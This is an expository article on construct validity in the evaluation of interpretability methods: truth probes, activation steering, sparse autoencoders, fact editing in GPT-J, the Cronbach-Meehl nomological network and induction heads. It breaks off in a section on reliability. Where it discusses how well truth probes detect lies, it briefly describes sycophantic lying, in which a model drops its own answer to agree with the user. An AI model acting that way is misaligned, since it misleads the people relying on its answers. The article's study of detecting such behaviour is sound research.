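# Construct Validity in the Evaluation of Interpretability Methods

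## What detection tasks, editing tasks and construct validity are

Construct validity is the degree to which a test score supports a claim about a property that nobody can observe directly, such as a person's anxiety. Psychologists developed the idea in the 1950s for questionnaires and ability tests. Researchers in interpretability, the branch of machine learning that studies how neural networks arrive at their outputs, now face a similar problem. They want methods that let them understand a network's mechanism, meaning the parts of the network that produce a given behavior and the operations by which they produce it. Because no instrument measures understanding, they set each method a task, such as detecting a concept inside the network or changing what the network does, and treat a good score as a sign that the method has captured the mechanism. The construct validity of these tasks depends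 on how well the scores support that conclusion.

### Inside a language model

Most of this work concerns language models. A language model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token as a long list of numbers, and passes the lists through a stack of layers, each of which adjusts every list slightly. The numbers the network computes while processing a particular text are its activations, and the list for one token after one layer is a hidden state. Activations change with the input, but the weights, which are learned during training and determine how each layer adjusts the lists, stay the same.

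Two sorts of component do the adjusting. Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens. A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, works on one token's list at a time, and its units are the neurons. For GPT-2, an early model from OpenAI, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Knowledge in GPT*, write the arithmetic as

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

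where $h_i^{(l)}$ is the hidden state of token $i$ after layer $l$, $a$ is what the attention heads add and $m$ is what the MLP adds. Each layer, in other words, adds to a running total. A vector that a researcher adds from outside travels on through the later layers just as a layer's own contribution does.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reviews the evidence that a single neuron or attention head often responds to several kinds of thing. Researchers therefore take two approaches. Some reverse-engineer the network by splitting it into parts and then working out what each part does. Others start with a concept, such as truth, and search for whatever in the network corresponds to it.

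The simplest tool for that search is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on hidden states. They run the network on labelled examples, record the hidden state at a chosen layer and token, and fit a vector $w$ so that

$$p(\text{concept present}) = \sigma\big(w \cdot (h - \mu)\big)$$

comes out high for the positive examples and low for the rest. Here $\mu$ is the average hidden state in the training set and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Geometrically, $w$ is a direction in the space of hidden states, and the further a hidden state lies along it, the more confident the probe. Training the probe leaves the network itself untouched.

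Steering changes the hidden states instead of reading them. The researcher adds a vector to the hidden states while the network is running, replacing $h$ with $h + \alpha v$ for some strength $\alpha$, and observes how the output changes. The network behaves as before once the researcher stops adding the vector, whereas a weight edit lasts because it alters the weights.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network, which researchers train on the activations of the first. It re-expresses each hidden state as a sum of directions from a very large dictionary,

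$$h \approx \sum_j f_j d_j$$

with nearly all the coefficients $f_j$ at zero. Nobody supplies labels. The hope, in the account of *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026), is that a sparse enough code will separate by itself into concepts that a human can name. Researchers can then watch a coefficient to detect something, or set it to zero to remove something. *RealControlBench* (2026) cites a case of removal in which switching off features associated with bias reduced demographic stereotypes and largely spared the model's ability to recognize demographic groups.

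### Reading truth and moving the Eiffel Tower

In a detection task, a method must determine from a network's internal activity whether a concept or state is present. The standard example is truth. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) presented evidence that large enough language models represent truth linearly, meaning that a single direction separates the hidden states of true statements from those of false ones. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) tested this at each layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers. The model read sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France." A separate probe for each layer was trained on the hidden state at the final full stop, where attention heads can draw on the whole sentence. The probes were scored by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a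 random true statement above a random false one; guessing gives 0.5. On held-out sentences about single facts, the probes scored close to 1 from layer 4 onward.

*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports a test of whether classifiers could do as well as probes from the wording of the statements alone, without access to the network's hidden states. On most truth datasets, these text-only classifiers stayed near chance. After training on plain and negated sentences about cities, the text-only classifier had an accuracy of 0.50 on negated statements about Spanish-English translation. The published probes had reached 0.96 and 0.99 on those statements, on two sizes of Llama-2. So the hidden states contain something for probes to find, at least on these datasets, but determining what it is takes more work.

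In an editing task, a method must change a network's behavior in a chosen way by altering its activity or its weights. Meng and colleagues set out to change GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, so that its output would place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Their measurements had suggested that the network retrieves a fact in the MLPs of the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name. A claim that a behavior or fact depends on particular parts of a network is called a localization. They then treated one weight matrix $W$ in one of those MLPs as a lookup table that takes a key vector and returns a value vector, and proceeded as follows.

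1. They computed a key $k_*$ for the Eiffel Tower by averaging the MLP's internal activity over short texts that end in the name.
2. They searched for a value $v_*$ that would make "Rome" the likely continuation if the MLP produced it at that point.
3. They changed the matrix to $\hat{W} = W + \Lambda (C^{-1}k_*)^T$, where $C$ summarizes the keys that occur in ordinary text. They chose the vector $\Lambda$ so that $\hat{W}k_* = v_*$ and the other entries in the table move as little as possible.

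After the change, a prompt about getting from Berlin to the Eiffel Tower led GPT-J to write about a train to Rome.

An edit could produce sentences like that by making the model output "Rome" for everything. Meng and colleagues therefore built a set of 21,919 false facts and measured three things: whether the edited model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one, whether it still does so when they rephrase the prompt, and whether it still places neighbors such as the Louvre in Paris. On GPT-J their method scored 99.9, 99.1 and 78.9 percent, while the unedited model scored 83.0 on the last measure. Ordinary fine-tuning, or further training on the new fact, scored 100 and 96.6 on the first two measures but only 10.3 on the third. It would have ranked first on the first measure alone. Meng and colleagues' method also has limits, several of which the blog post *But is it really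 in Rome?* later collected. They had already noted one of these, that an edit works in only one direction, so changing the model's output about the Space Needle does not change its output about Seattle's iconic landmark.

### From a score to a mechanism

Tasks such as editing a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome matter because of what researchers infer from the results, since hardly anyone needs the edited model itself. When a method scores well, researchers infer that it has captured something about the network's mechanism, and therefore that they can rely on it in new cases, including cases that nobody has thought to test.

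Researchers make these inferences openly. Meng and colleagues wrote that intervening on the weights let them "verify our understanding" of how the network organizes facts. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) starts from the idea that sufficiently general truth representations should make it possible to detect a model's falsehoods in any domain.

Each inference needs its own support. Truth probes had been scoring well for some years when Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* that it was still unclear how the directions these probes find emerge. High probe scores had not explained this, so they built a one-layer toy model to demonstrate one possible mechanism. If true statements tend to appear near other true statements in the training text, separating true from false helps the model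 predict what comes next.

Generalization to new cases can fail even more plainly. Poulis and colleagues took probes from layers 4 to 10 that were nearly perfect on plain sentences and applied them to negated ones such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia." The AUROC fell to about 0, well below the 0.5 expected from chance, which means the probes ranked false statements above true ones almost without exception. This would be expected if they responded to whether the city and the country belong together, regardless of the word "not." Probes from the middle layers did not have this problem. Ying and colleagues found a different failure in a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B. Probes trained on one type of truth scored above 0.95 on that type, but only around 0.55 on sycophantic lying, in which a model drops its own answer to agree with the user's. Training on all the domains together restored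 good performance, so the model does seem to have a general direction that the narrower training failed to find.

Construct validity became a more pressing concern in December 2025, when Neel Nanda and colleagues on Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced that they had moved away from trying to reverse engineer networks completely and would measure their progress by proxy tasks. Success on a proxy task counts as evidence of progress on a goal that is harder to measure, in their case making advanced AI safe. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which they graded by how accurately a few features could reconstruct the activations. They felt afterwards that they had learned more from tasks, such as testing whether a probe built on sparse features still works on unfamiliar data, which it mostly did not. They also recognized that a proxy task can mislead,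 since a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions would score well on a benchmark full of them. Other researchers dispute the new approach, but a team that chooses its methods by task scores has a strong reason to find out what those scores measure.

### Attributes without a criterion

Psychologists had faced a similar problem with their tests. At one time they commonly validated a test against a criterion, an outcome that everyone accepted as the thing of interest. For example, an employer who wants productive workers can test how well applicants handle blocks, record their output later and compute the correlation between the test scores and the output. The employer does not care about blocks and needs no theory of what the test measures. Examiners can instead validate a school examination by showing that the questions are a fair sample of the material.

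Some attributes allow neither. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) describes an imaginary psychologist who thinks that the way patients copy a certain dotted figure reveals "compulsive rigidity," and who checks this against psychiatrists' ratings. One patient does nothing unusual with the dots, but the psychiatrist has rated him as rigid because he leaned over to straighten a desk blotter, though he otherwise seemed easygoing. Cronbach and Meehl ask, in effect, why the blotter should count as better evidence than the dots. Both are small samples of a trait that nobody has seen directly, and calling one of them the criterion does not make it a better measure.

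A committee of the American Psychological Association had run into the same difficulty between 1950 and 1954, while deciding what psychologists should investigate about a test before publishing it. Two of its members, Paul Meehl and R. C. Challman, were considering projective techniques, such as inkblot tests, and formulated the idea of construct validity in response. Cronbach and Meehl then developed the idea at length. They used "construct" to mean an attribute that psychologists suppose people have and expect to show up in their test performance. In interpretability, the construct is understanding of a network's mechanism, and the performance is a detection or editing score.

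Cronbach and Meehl's worked example is a test, X, proposed as a measure of proneness to anxiety. Scores on X correlate .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. This is enough to show that X predicts sweating, but not that it measures anxiety, because X might instead measure academic ambition, and ambitious students would also sweat. So the investigator gathers more facts. X correlates .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a person is, .55 with the loss of intellectual efficiency under painful electric shocks, and .68 with an established anxiety scale. Patients diagnosed with anxiety score highest and psychopaths lowest. X hardly correlates with social class or vocational aim, which counts heavily against the ambition explanation. The case that X measures anxiety rests on how well the whole pattern fits the predictions of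 a theory of anxiety. Cronbach and Meehl use the term "nomological network" for such a set of predicted relations between a construct, other constructs and observations.

Psychologists define reliability as the share of the variation in a score that would recur if the measurement were repeated. In the example, if the same people took test X again next week and their ranking came out scrambled, X could not be measuring a lasting trait. But high reliability does not show that a test measures the trait it is meant to measure. *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* (Schimmack, 2021) gives the example of using hair length to measure intelligence. Anyone with a ruler can measure hair length consistently, but it is worthless as a measure of intelligence.

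Convergent validity is evidence that different methods of measuring the same construct agree. In the anxiety example, if X is a questionnaire like the established scale, its .45 correlation with the fraternity brothers' ratings may be better evidence than its .68 correlation with that scale. Two questionnaires can agree because the same people give flattering answers to both, and Schimmack argues that correlations between measures that share a method cannot be used to examine convergent validity. Variation that comes from the method rather than the construct is called method variance. In 1959 Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske devised a table, the multitrait-multimethod matrix, to separate it from variation that comes from the construct.

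Discriminant validity is evidence that a score does not track a different construct in place of the intended one. Near-zero correlations with social class and vocational aim are easy to obtain. Depression is harder to separate from anxiety because anxious people are often depressed too, so even a good anxiety test will correlate with depression. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026), which uses the same two constructs with their roles reversed, describes one way to compare how well a score predicts outcomes of the intended construct and outcomes of its rival. If an anxiety score predicts depressive episodes better than panic attacks, it probably measures depression more than anxiety.

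Construct validity is a matter of degree, and Cronbach and Meehl wanted investigators to state that degree for each test. Psychology developed this theory but has often neglected to apply it, and Schimmack complains that few psychologists have ever reported how valid their tests are. The limited evidence he cites from studies with several methods suggests that between 30 and 50 percent of the variance in rating scales reflects the construct.

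### How the idea reached machine learning

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) credits Jacobs and Wallach (2019) with bringing this vocabulary into machine learning in *Measurement and Fairness*, which a conference on fairness and accountability published in 2021. They observe that computational systems are full of constructs, which are quantities such as teacher effectiveness or risk of reoffending that people have to infer from data through a chain of assumptions. They argue that computer scientists tend to check whether a system predicts well on new data but not whether those assumptions hold.

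Jacobs and Wallach describe a respected New York teacher whose effectiveness score rose from 6 out of 100 one year to 96 the next. Teaching is unlikely to change that much in a year, so the score was unreliable. They also discuss several American healthcare models that selected patients for extra help by predicting their future costs, on the assumption that costs reflect needs. Black and white patients with similar needs had very different costs, and only 18 percent of the patients selected by one such model were Black. Convergent evidence can also mislead. A score for the risk of reoffending that relies on arrest records will agree with other scores that rely on arrest records, but this agreement is not evidence about crimes that led to no arrest.

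Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) later reviewed language-model benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters*. They used keywords and screening to select 445 benchmarks from 46,114 conference articles. For each benchmark, 29 expert reviewers collectively recorded the phenomenon it is meant to measure, the task, the scoring metric, and the claim its authors drew from the results. In GSM8K, for instance, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is solving grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer.

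Of the 445 articles, 78.2 percent defined their phenomenon, but 47.8 percent of those definitions concerned something contested, such as harmlessness. Evidence for construct validity appeared in 53.4 percent of the articles, a generous figure because it includes those that only suggested their design captured users' intentions better than earlier ones. Only 16.0 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models. These percentages are somewhat rough because reviewers who coded the same article agreed only moderately (a chance-corrected agreement of .524, where 1 is perfect), but the use of such estimates or tests would still be uncommon after any plausible correction. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) has since applied convergent and discriminant validity to 56 AI benchmarks.

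Detection and editing tasks test an interpretability method by applying it to a language model, whereas benchmarks usually test the model itself. A high score on these tasks may therefore reflect the method, the model or the dataset. In *Decodability Is Not Validity*, Klein (2026) applied construct validity to the evaluation of probes. He focused on nuisance attributes, which are properties distinct from the target concept that may be correlated with it in the data, as when restaurant reviewers who praise the service also tend to praise the food.

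## Defining mechanistic understanding by the predictions it makes

A researcher who says that a method has captured a network's mechanism may mean any of several things, and some of them need much stronger evidence than others. Consider the direction that a truth probe finds, or truthfulness direction for short. Someone who announces that it shows how a model handles truth could be making any of these claims:

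1. The information is present. Anyone who can read the hidden states can tell true statements from false ones.
2. The model uses the information. Later layers compute with it, so the output would be different without it.
3. Changing the information controls behavior. Moving a hidden state along the direction makes the model treat a false statement as true.
4. The model runs a stated algorithm. For example, it retrieves the country that goes with a city, compares it with the country named in the sentence, and writes the result along the direction.
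5. A researcher can predict new cases. From the account of the mechanism, she can work out what the model will do with sentences that nobody has tried.

### What each score can support

A good detection score is direct evidence that the information is present, but weak evidence for the other claims, because a network can carry information it never uses. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives cases from brains and artificial networks. Researchers can decode the category of an object a person is looking at from activity across much of the visual system, yet only some of that activity predicts how the person will categorize the object. Artificial networks can encode linguistic properties that their training task does not require.

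To find out whether the model uses the information, a researcher has to remove or change it and watch the output. An editing score measures the effect, but it is easy to overinterpret. If adding a vector changes the output, the researcher can control the behavior, but the model may normally produce the same output by another route. Removing something, called ablation, tests use more directly, but the rest of the system reacts to the removal. When scientists briefly silence a certain song region in a zebra finch's brain, its singing breaks down at once, but when they permanently destroy the region, the bird soon recovers. Hu and colleagues attribute the difference to the disruption that sudden silencing causes in downstream circuits. In language models, later components partly compensate for ablated attention heads, by an amount that varies with the input. A small effect may therefore mean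 that the model has a substitute, and a large one may mean that the removal disturbed something else.

Neither score is enough to support a claim about an algorithm, because many accounts of what a component does would predict that removing it hurts performance. Hu and colleagues recommend first stating the operation, then deriving where an effect should appear, which later quantities should change, and which should not. In their best example, from the mouse brain, activity in both hemispheres of a motor area predicts which movement a mouse will make while it waits to move. When experimenters briefly silenced one hemisphere, its activity pattern soon returned, but when they silenced both, the pattern had not returned by the end of the wait. Each hemisphere can therefore hold the plan and restore it in the other, which silencing either one alone could not have revealed.

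| Claim | Detection score | Editing score |
|---|---|---|
| The information is present | Direct evidence | Indirect evidence at best |
| The model uses it | Shows only that it could | Evidence if the edit removes the information, allowing for compensation |
| Changing it controls behavior | No evidence | Direct evidence, for the prompts and strengths in the test |
| The model runs a stated algorithm | Evidence only if the algorithm predicts where the information appears | Evidence only if the algorithm predicts what this edit changes and leaves alone |
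| A researcher can predict new cases | Evidence if she made the predictions before seeing unfamiliar data | The same |

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts interpretability claims using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder. The lowest rung covers associations, the middle rung covers the effects of interventions, and the top rung covers counterfactuals, or what would have happened on the same input if something inside the model had been different. Evidence from one rung does not establish a claim on a higher one. For example, if a probe on one layer predicts when a model will refuse a request, then refusal is decodable from that layer, but this does not show that the layer computes refusal. An earlier layer might encode some other concept that affects both the hidden state and the refusal.

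Joshi and colleagues list seven inferences that interpretability researchers often draw without enough evidence. Researchers conclude that a model computes with a concept because a probe can decode it, and they infer causation from correlation. They also speak of *the* truthfulness direction when a probe has found only the single most predictive direction in its training data. The concept may occupy several dimensions, in which case probes trained on different datasets will find different directions, each capturing part of it. After editing a model, researchers may conclude that a component is necessary for a behavior when they have shown only that it is sufficient, or that they have found the only circuit when several may produce the same outputs. With any method, they may extend a result from the prompts they tested to prompts in general. Finally, they may take a sparse autoencoder's low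 training error as proof that its dictionary matches the network's own features, although other dictionaries may reconstruct the activations equally well. The same problem applies to similar methods.

### How often papers go beyond their evidence

In a pilot study of 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues compared the rung of each method with the rung implied by the wording of the claim. Of 185 claims, 53.5 percent were worded in a way that allowed a stronger reading than the method supports. The share falls to 47.0 percent if conventional phrases such as "the circuit" are excused. The mean rate was higher in papers that set out to discover circuits (0.64) than in papers on applied systems (0.35). Seven language models labelled the claims with moderate agreement (0.56), and people checked a portion of the labels. The scheme is also strict, since it places "encodes" on the top rung, though many researchers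 use the word to mean only "is decodable from." Joshi and colleagues say that they measured how readers could misunderstand the claims, and that the findings themselves may be sound.

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, examined whether ten prominent papers stated and tested their identification assumptions, the conditions that must hold for a causal conclusion to follow from a result. For instance, activation patching replaces part of a network's activity with activity from another run, and a researcher who infers a mechanism from the effect assumes that the replacement did not act through a normally dormant pathway. Lin and Liu selected the papers to cover several methods, and one person coded them. None had a section on identification assumptions, although six discussed them in part, and none tested an assumption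 in a way that could have refuted it. Five offered a validation metric, such as the size of an ablation effect, as causal support without separately stating what the causal claim assumes, and three more did so with caveats. The other two were written mainly to criticize such metrics.

An extension to 30 papers, with two coders, again found no dedicated sections. It also found that 19 to 26 of the papers substituted a metric for an assumption, depending on how the coders' disagreements are settled. These results deserve less weight because the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, and an abstract is not expected to show whether a paper has a section on assumptions. The coders also agreed poorly on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions (a chance-corrected agreement of 0.26). Neither sample is random. The case for disclosure rests mostly on the ten papers that the coder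 searched in full, and on the logical point that an effect does not identify its cause.

### Two ways a test can fail

Psychometricians call the two standard faults of a test construct underrepresentation, where the test covers too little of the construct, and construct-irrelevant variance, where something other than the construct affects the scores. Cronbach and Meehl described both without using these terms. Hours since the last meal, for example, underrepresent hunger as a bodily need because they leave out how much energy the animal has spent. An example of irrelevant variance is a reasoning test whose scores depended heavily on a habit of answering "probably true" instead of "certainly true," whatever the question.

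A detection task underrepresents the construct when researchers test a truth probe only on the type of truth it was trained on. The probe's high score on that task does not reveal the near-failure on sycophantic lies that Ying and colleagues found. Editing tasks have the same problem when they test a changed fact in only one direction. Meng and colleagues' edit to a fact about the Space Needle, which worked in only one direction, would pass such a test.

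Irrelevant variance probably explains why the early-layer probes of Poulis and colleagues did so well on plain sentences, where the association between a city and a country coincides with truth. For editing, Lin and Liu cite an experiment in which Makelov and colleagues (2024) patched what looked like the right direction for a known feature and got the expected change in behavior. Patching a second direction, orthogonal to the first, produced the same change, so the size of the change could not show that the model depends on the first direction.

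A test can both cover too little and give unearned credit, and one fault may cause the other. Because the plain sentences left out negation, association could be mistaken for truth. Adding negated sentences widens the coverage and removes the unearned credit. More often the two faults need different remedies, since a larger collection of plain sentences would only have measured the wrong thing more precisely.

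### Cronbach and Meehl's network

A researcher needs some account of the construct itself to know what a test leaves out or what else it measures. Cronbach and Meehl proposed the nomological network (from a Greek root meaning "lawful," as Trochim explains in *The Nomological Network*) and set it out in six principles.

1. To make clear what something is, one states the laws in which it occurs. "Truthfulness direction" means whatever the accepted statements about it jointly imply.
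2. The laws can connect observations with each other, constructs with observations, or constructs with other constructs. They can be statistical. "Statements that the model rates as true lie further along the direction" connects a construct with something a researcher can measure.
3. At least some of the laws have to involve observations. A construct may be many steps of reasoning away from any measurement, but a construct with no such connection is inadmissible.
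4. Learning more about a construct means adding laws to the network or making the existing ones more definite. A new construct has few connections, and its meaning is correspondingly loose.
5. A new construct or relation earns its place if it leads to predictions that observation confirms, or if it lets fewer laws predict the same observations. When an observation does not fit, the scientist has some freedom in choosing which part to change.
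6. Two very different procedures measure the same thing if the network ties both to the same construct. Physicists speak of the temperature of the sun and the temperature of a gas in a room, though no instrument measures both.

An example from psychology shows why a list of correlations is not enough. One scale of the MMPI, a long personality questionnaire, came from comparing ordinary people with patients whom psychiatrists had diagnosed as psychopathic. Later studies found high scores among hunters who had carelessly shot someone, professional actors, and pupils whose classmates rated them as irresponsible. Cronbach and Meehl challenge the reader to write a short description of behavior that covers both the hunters and the actors. Yet clinicians who knew the scale could guess these results in advance. A sketchy theory of a personality type connected the results, and the varied successful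 predictions supported it more than several predictions about very similar behavior would have.

A failed prediction can mean that the test does not measure the construct, that the theory is wrong, or that the experiment was poor. A researcher who blames the theory may repair it, for instance by splitting one construct into two, but then has to test the repaired version on new data, because it may fit only the peculiarities of the old sample. The users of a construct also have to accept roughly the same network. If one psychologist takes "aggressiveness" to mean open assault and another includes repressed hostility, evidence that convinces the second that a test measures aggressiveness may convince the first that it does not. Researchers who disagree about whether "truth" means agreement with the world or agreement with what the model would assert have the same problem.

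*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) favors this approach over rival theories of validity for testing language models, but concedes that the main difficulty is building the network. For interpretability, the unsigned website Mechanistic Validity sets a useful minimum requirement that a construct connect to observations other than those it was designed to explain. Otherwise, it only re-describes the data.

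### A truthfulness direction and a rival reading

Suppose a probe finds a direction that separates true from false statements about cities. The direction might track truth, or it might track how familiar a sentence is from the training text. True sentences about capitals are presumably more common in that text than false ones, so both readings fit the result equally well. They make different predictions in some other cases.

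| Experiment | If the direction tracks truth | If it tracks common phrasing | Does it separate them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test the probe on a new topic, such as chemistry | True statements score higher | True statements score higher, being more common | No |
| Keep the sentence, but change its truth value through the context | The score changes | The score stays the same | Yes |
| Keep the truth value, but reword the sentence awkwardly | The score stays the same | The score falls | Yes |
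| Remove the direction (ablation) | The model judges statements less well, but predicts ordinary text about as well as before | The model becomes worse at both | Only if the researcher measures both |
| Add the direction (steering) | The model accepts false statements and draws conclusions from them | The model drifts toward stock phrases, and may also answer "true" more often | Only if the test goes beyond true-or-false answers |
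| Compare cheerful with gloomy statements that are equally true and equally common | No difference | No difference | No |

Transfer to new topics does little to rule out the explanation that the direction tracks common phrasing, though it would be evidence that the probe had not merely memorized cities. The sentiment row doesn't help rule out common phrasing either, but it is useful for testing whether the direction tracks a positive tone. A row's value depends on the rival explanation being tested, so a researcher can't tell which rows to fill in without naming a rival.

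A test can change a sentence's truth value without changing its wording by altering the text that precedes it. The test sentence might be "The key is in the blue box." In one version, the preceding text says that Anna moved the key from the red box to the blue box, and in the other that she moved it from the blue box to the red box. Both versions contain the same words, so repetition doesn't make the test sentence more familiar in one than in the other. Half of the stories should name the destination before the origin, because otherwise a probe could succeed by responding to the box mentioned last.

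If the score does not change, any of Cronbach and Meehl's three explanations could apply. The direction may not track truth. The theory may be wrong, because the model might represent what is true in the world and what is true in a story along different directions. Or the model may be too weak to follow the key, in which case the experiment does not test the prediction. Researchers can check for this by asking the model where the key is. A researcher who decides to split truth into two constructs should then test the split on new stories and facts.

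Bayes' rule gives a way to put a size on the difference between rows. If $T$ is the truth reading, $C$ the common-phrasing reading and $r$ a result, then

$$\frac{P(T \mid r)}{P(C \mid r)} = \frac{P(T)}{P(C)} \times \frac{P(r \mid T)}{P(r \mid C)}$$

Suppose, for illustration, that a probe transfers to a new topic with probability 0.9 if its direction tracks truth and 0.8 if it tracks common phrasing. Observing transfer then multiplies the odds in favor of truth by 1.125. Suppose also that the probability of the score changing while the wording stays fixed is 0.8 if the direction tracks truth and 0.1 if it tracks phrasing. Observing that change multiplies the odds by 8. Transfer to ten more topics would not multiply the odds by 1.125 ten times, because a probe that transfers to one topic will probably transfer to the next whether it tracks truth or phrasing. This arithmetic supports Cronbach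 and Meehl's preference for varied predictions.

Some published results already belong in such a table. Text-only classifiers stay near chance on most truth datasets, which counts against a crude version of the rival, in which the dataset's wording reveals the answer. This is weaker evidence against familiarity, because a classifier trained on only a small set of statements cannot learn which phrases were common in the model's training text. Probes from the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also work on negated sentences, which is strong evidence against the reading that they respond to cities and countries belonging together. It is weaker evidence that they don't respond to common phrasing, because "Paris is not in France" and "Paris is not in Australia" are both unusual sentences.

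Joshi and colleagues apply the same reasoning to proxy tasks. Success on a proxy task supports a broader conclusion only to the extent that it rules out internal explanations that would also pass the proxy task but fail at the real goal.

### Induction heads

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studies attention heads that complete a repeated pattern. If the text contains token A followed by token B, and A appears again, the head raises the probability of B. A head counts as an induction head only if, on a repeated sequence of random tokens, it both attends to the token that came after the earlier A and makes the model more likely to output that token.

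According to the claim, a head in an earlier layer copies information about each token's predecessor into that token's hidden state. The induction head can then attend to a token whose predecessor matches the current token. Because this takes two heads in sequence, a one-layer model should have no induction heads.

Olsson and colleagues connected induction heads to in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text in the prompt to improve its predictions. They measured this by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Across 34 models, they found that this gap grew abruptly early in training, from less than 0.15 nats (a unit of prediction error) to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. Induction heads formed in the same window. One-layer models showed neither change. On the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, models were better after this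 window at finishing the name "Dursleys" when it had appeared earlier, and worse at predicting "Potter" after "Mrs," because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

They also made a riskier prediction. Attention heads find earlier tokens by comparing a query vector from the current token with a key vector $k_j$ from each token $j$. If one-layer models lack in-context learning only because their keys carry no information about the preceding token, then supplying that information should be enough. So they changed the keys to

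$$\tilde{k}_j = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + \big(1 - \sigma(\alpha)\big)\,k_{j-1}$$

where $\alpha$ is a number that each head learns and $\sigma$ is the same function as in a probe. With this change one-layer models did acquire in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it earlier than before.

The claim links an attention pattern, a composition of two heads, a behavior and an event in training, and the prediction about each could have failed separately. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* lists six such predictions in a table and marks all of them as confirmed. Olsson and colleagues were more cautious. When they removed induction heads from small attention-only models, nearly all the in-context learning disappeared. They did not run these ablations on their largest models, and rated the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning there as correlational. They also allowed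 that the formation of induction heads and the improvement in in-context learning during training might have a common cause, such as the model's learning to combine layers at all.

Later work has supported some of these connections and weakened one. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) analyzed the training of a simplified model and found that the time until an induction head forms grows with the square of the context length, which makes the training prediction far more specific. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) added another connection. It found that some heads carry information about which hidden set of transition rules a sequence follows, and that removing these heads made induction heads worse at learning from the context.

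The connection to in-context learning is the weak one. Many people use that term to mean few-shot learning, in which a model learns a task from a few worked examples in the prompt. Crosbie and Shutova, in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024), found that few-shot performance fell when they blocked the induction attention pattern in only 1 to 3 percent of induction heads. This seemed to extend the original claim to larger models. Yin and Steinhardt, in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025), then compared induction heads with a proposed alternative, function-vector heads, whose outputs carry a compact representation of the task. Researchers identify function-vector heads by taking a head's average output on good examples, inserting it into a prompt whose examples have shuffled answers, and measuring how much more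 probable the right answer becomes.

In 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, few heads ranked in the top 2 percent for both induction and function-vector scores. The two scores still correlate, and in most models the leading function-vector heads were at about the 90th to 95th percentile for induction. Removing induction heads therefore tends to remove some function-vector heads too. When Yin and Steinhardt kept the leading function-vector heads and removed induction heads from models above a billion parameters, few-shot accuracy fell about as little as when they removed random heads. Accuracy still fell sharply when they removed function-vector heads and kept the leading induction heads.

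Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by the gap in loss between early and late tokens. On that measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, though the margin shrank as models grew. The term "in-context learning" had been covering two constructs, and a different kind of head mattered most to each. Splitting a construct in this way is the kind of repair Cronbach and Meehl described. During training, many function-vector heads begin as induction heads and change later, but Yin and Steinhardt saw no head change in the other direction.

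Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, mixed short repeated sequences into the training text of models with up to a billion parameters, holding total computation fixed. This reliably raised induction activity but did not reliably improve few-shot performance, and on one set of tasks the largest model did best when trained on natural text alone. Removing the strongest induction heads also did the most relative damage in the models trained only on natural text. Ranking the models by attention pattern alone would have put them in the wrong order.

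The importance of induction heads also depends on the model's architecture and training. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) compares a standard three-billion-parameter model with models that gain layers during training or run the same layers repeatedly. The grown and looped models rely more on induction heads than the standard model does, both for few-shot tasks and for predicting tokens late in a text. Yin and Steinhardt's result therefore does not hold to the same degree for every architecture.

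None of this has overturned the account of how an induction head completes a repeated pattern. Because the original claim had separate parts, researchers could tell which part the new evidence contradicted. A claim about a truthfulness direction based on a probe score has fewer parts to check, although Ravfogel and colleagues' toy model suggests a check on how training produces the direction. If such directions arise because true statements appear near other true statements, a model trained on text without that clustering should be less likely to form one.

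## Reliability, control tasks and untrained-network baselines

Researchers test predictions about a truthfulness direction by computing a score. Before interpreting it, they should check whether it stays similar on new batches of prompts and whether an untrained network scores just as high. A score that changes between batches reflects the particular prompts used, while one that an untrained network can match reflects the method or the dataset. In either case, the score is not evidence about the trained network's mechanism.

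### Observed scores and true scores

Classical test theory, psychology's standard account of measurement error, treats an observed score $X$ as the sum of two parts:

$$X = T + E$$

The true score $T$ is the average that the same measurement would give over endless repetitions, and the error $E$ is whatever this occasion adds or takes away. Since $E$ averages zero and does not correlate with $T$, their variances add, and reliability is the share that belongs to $T$:

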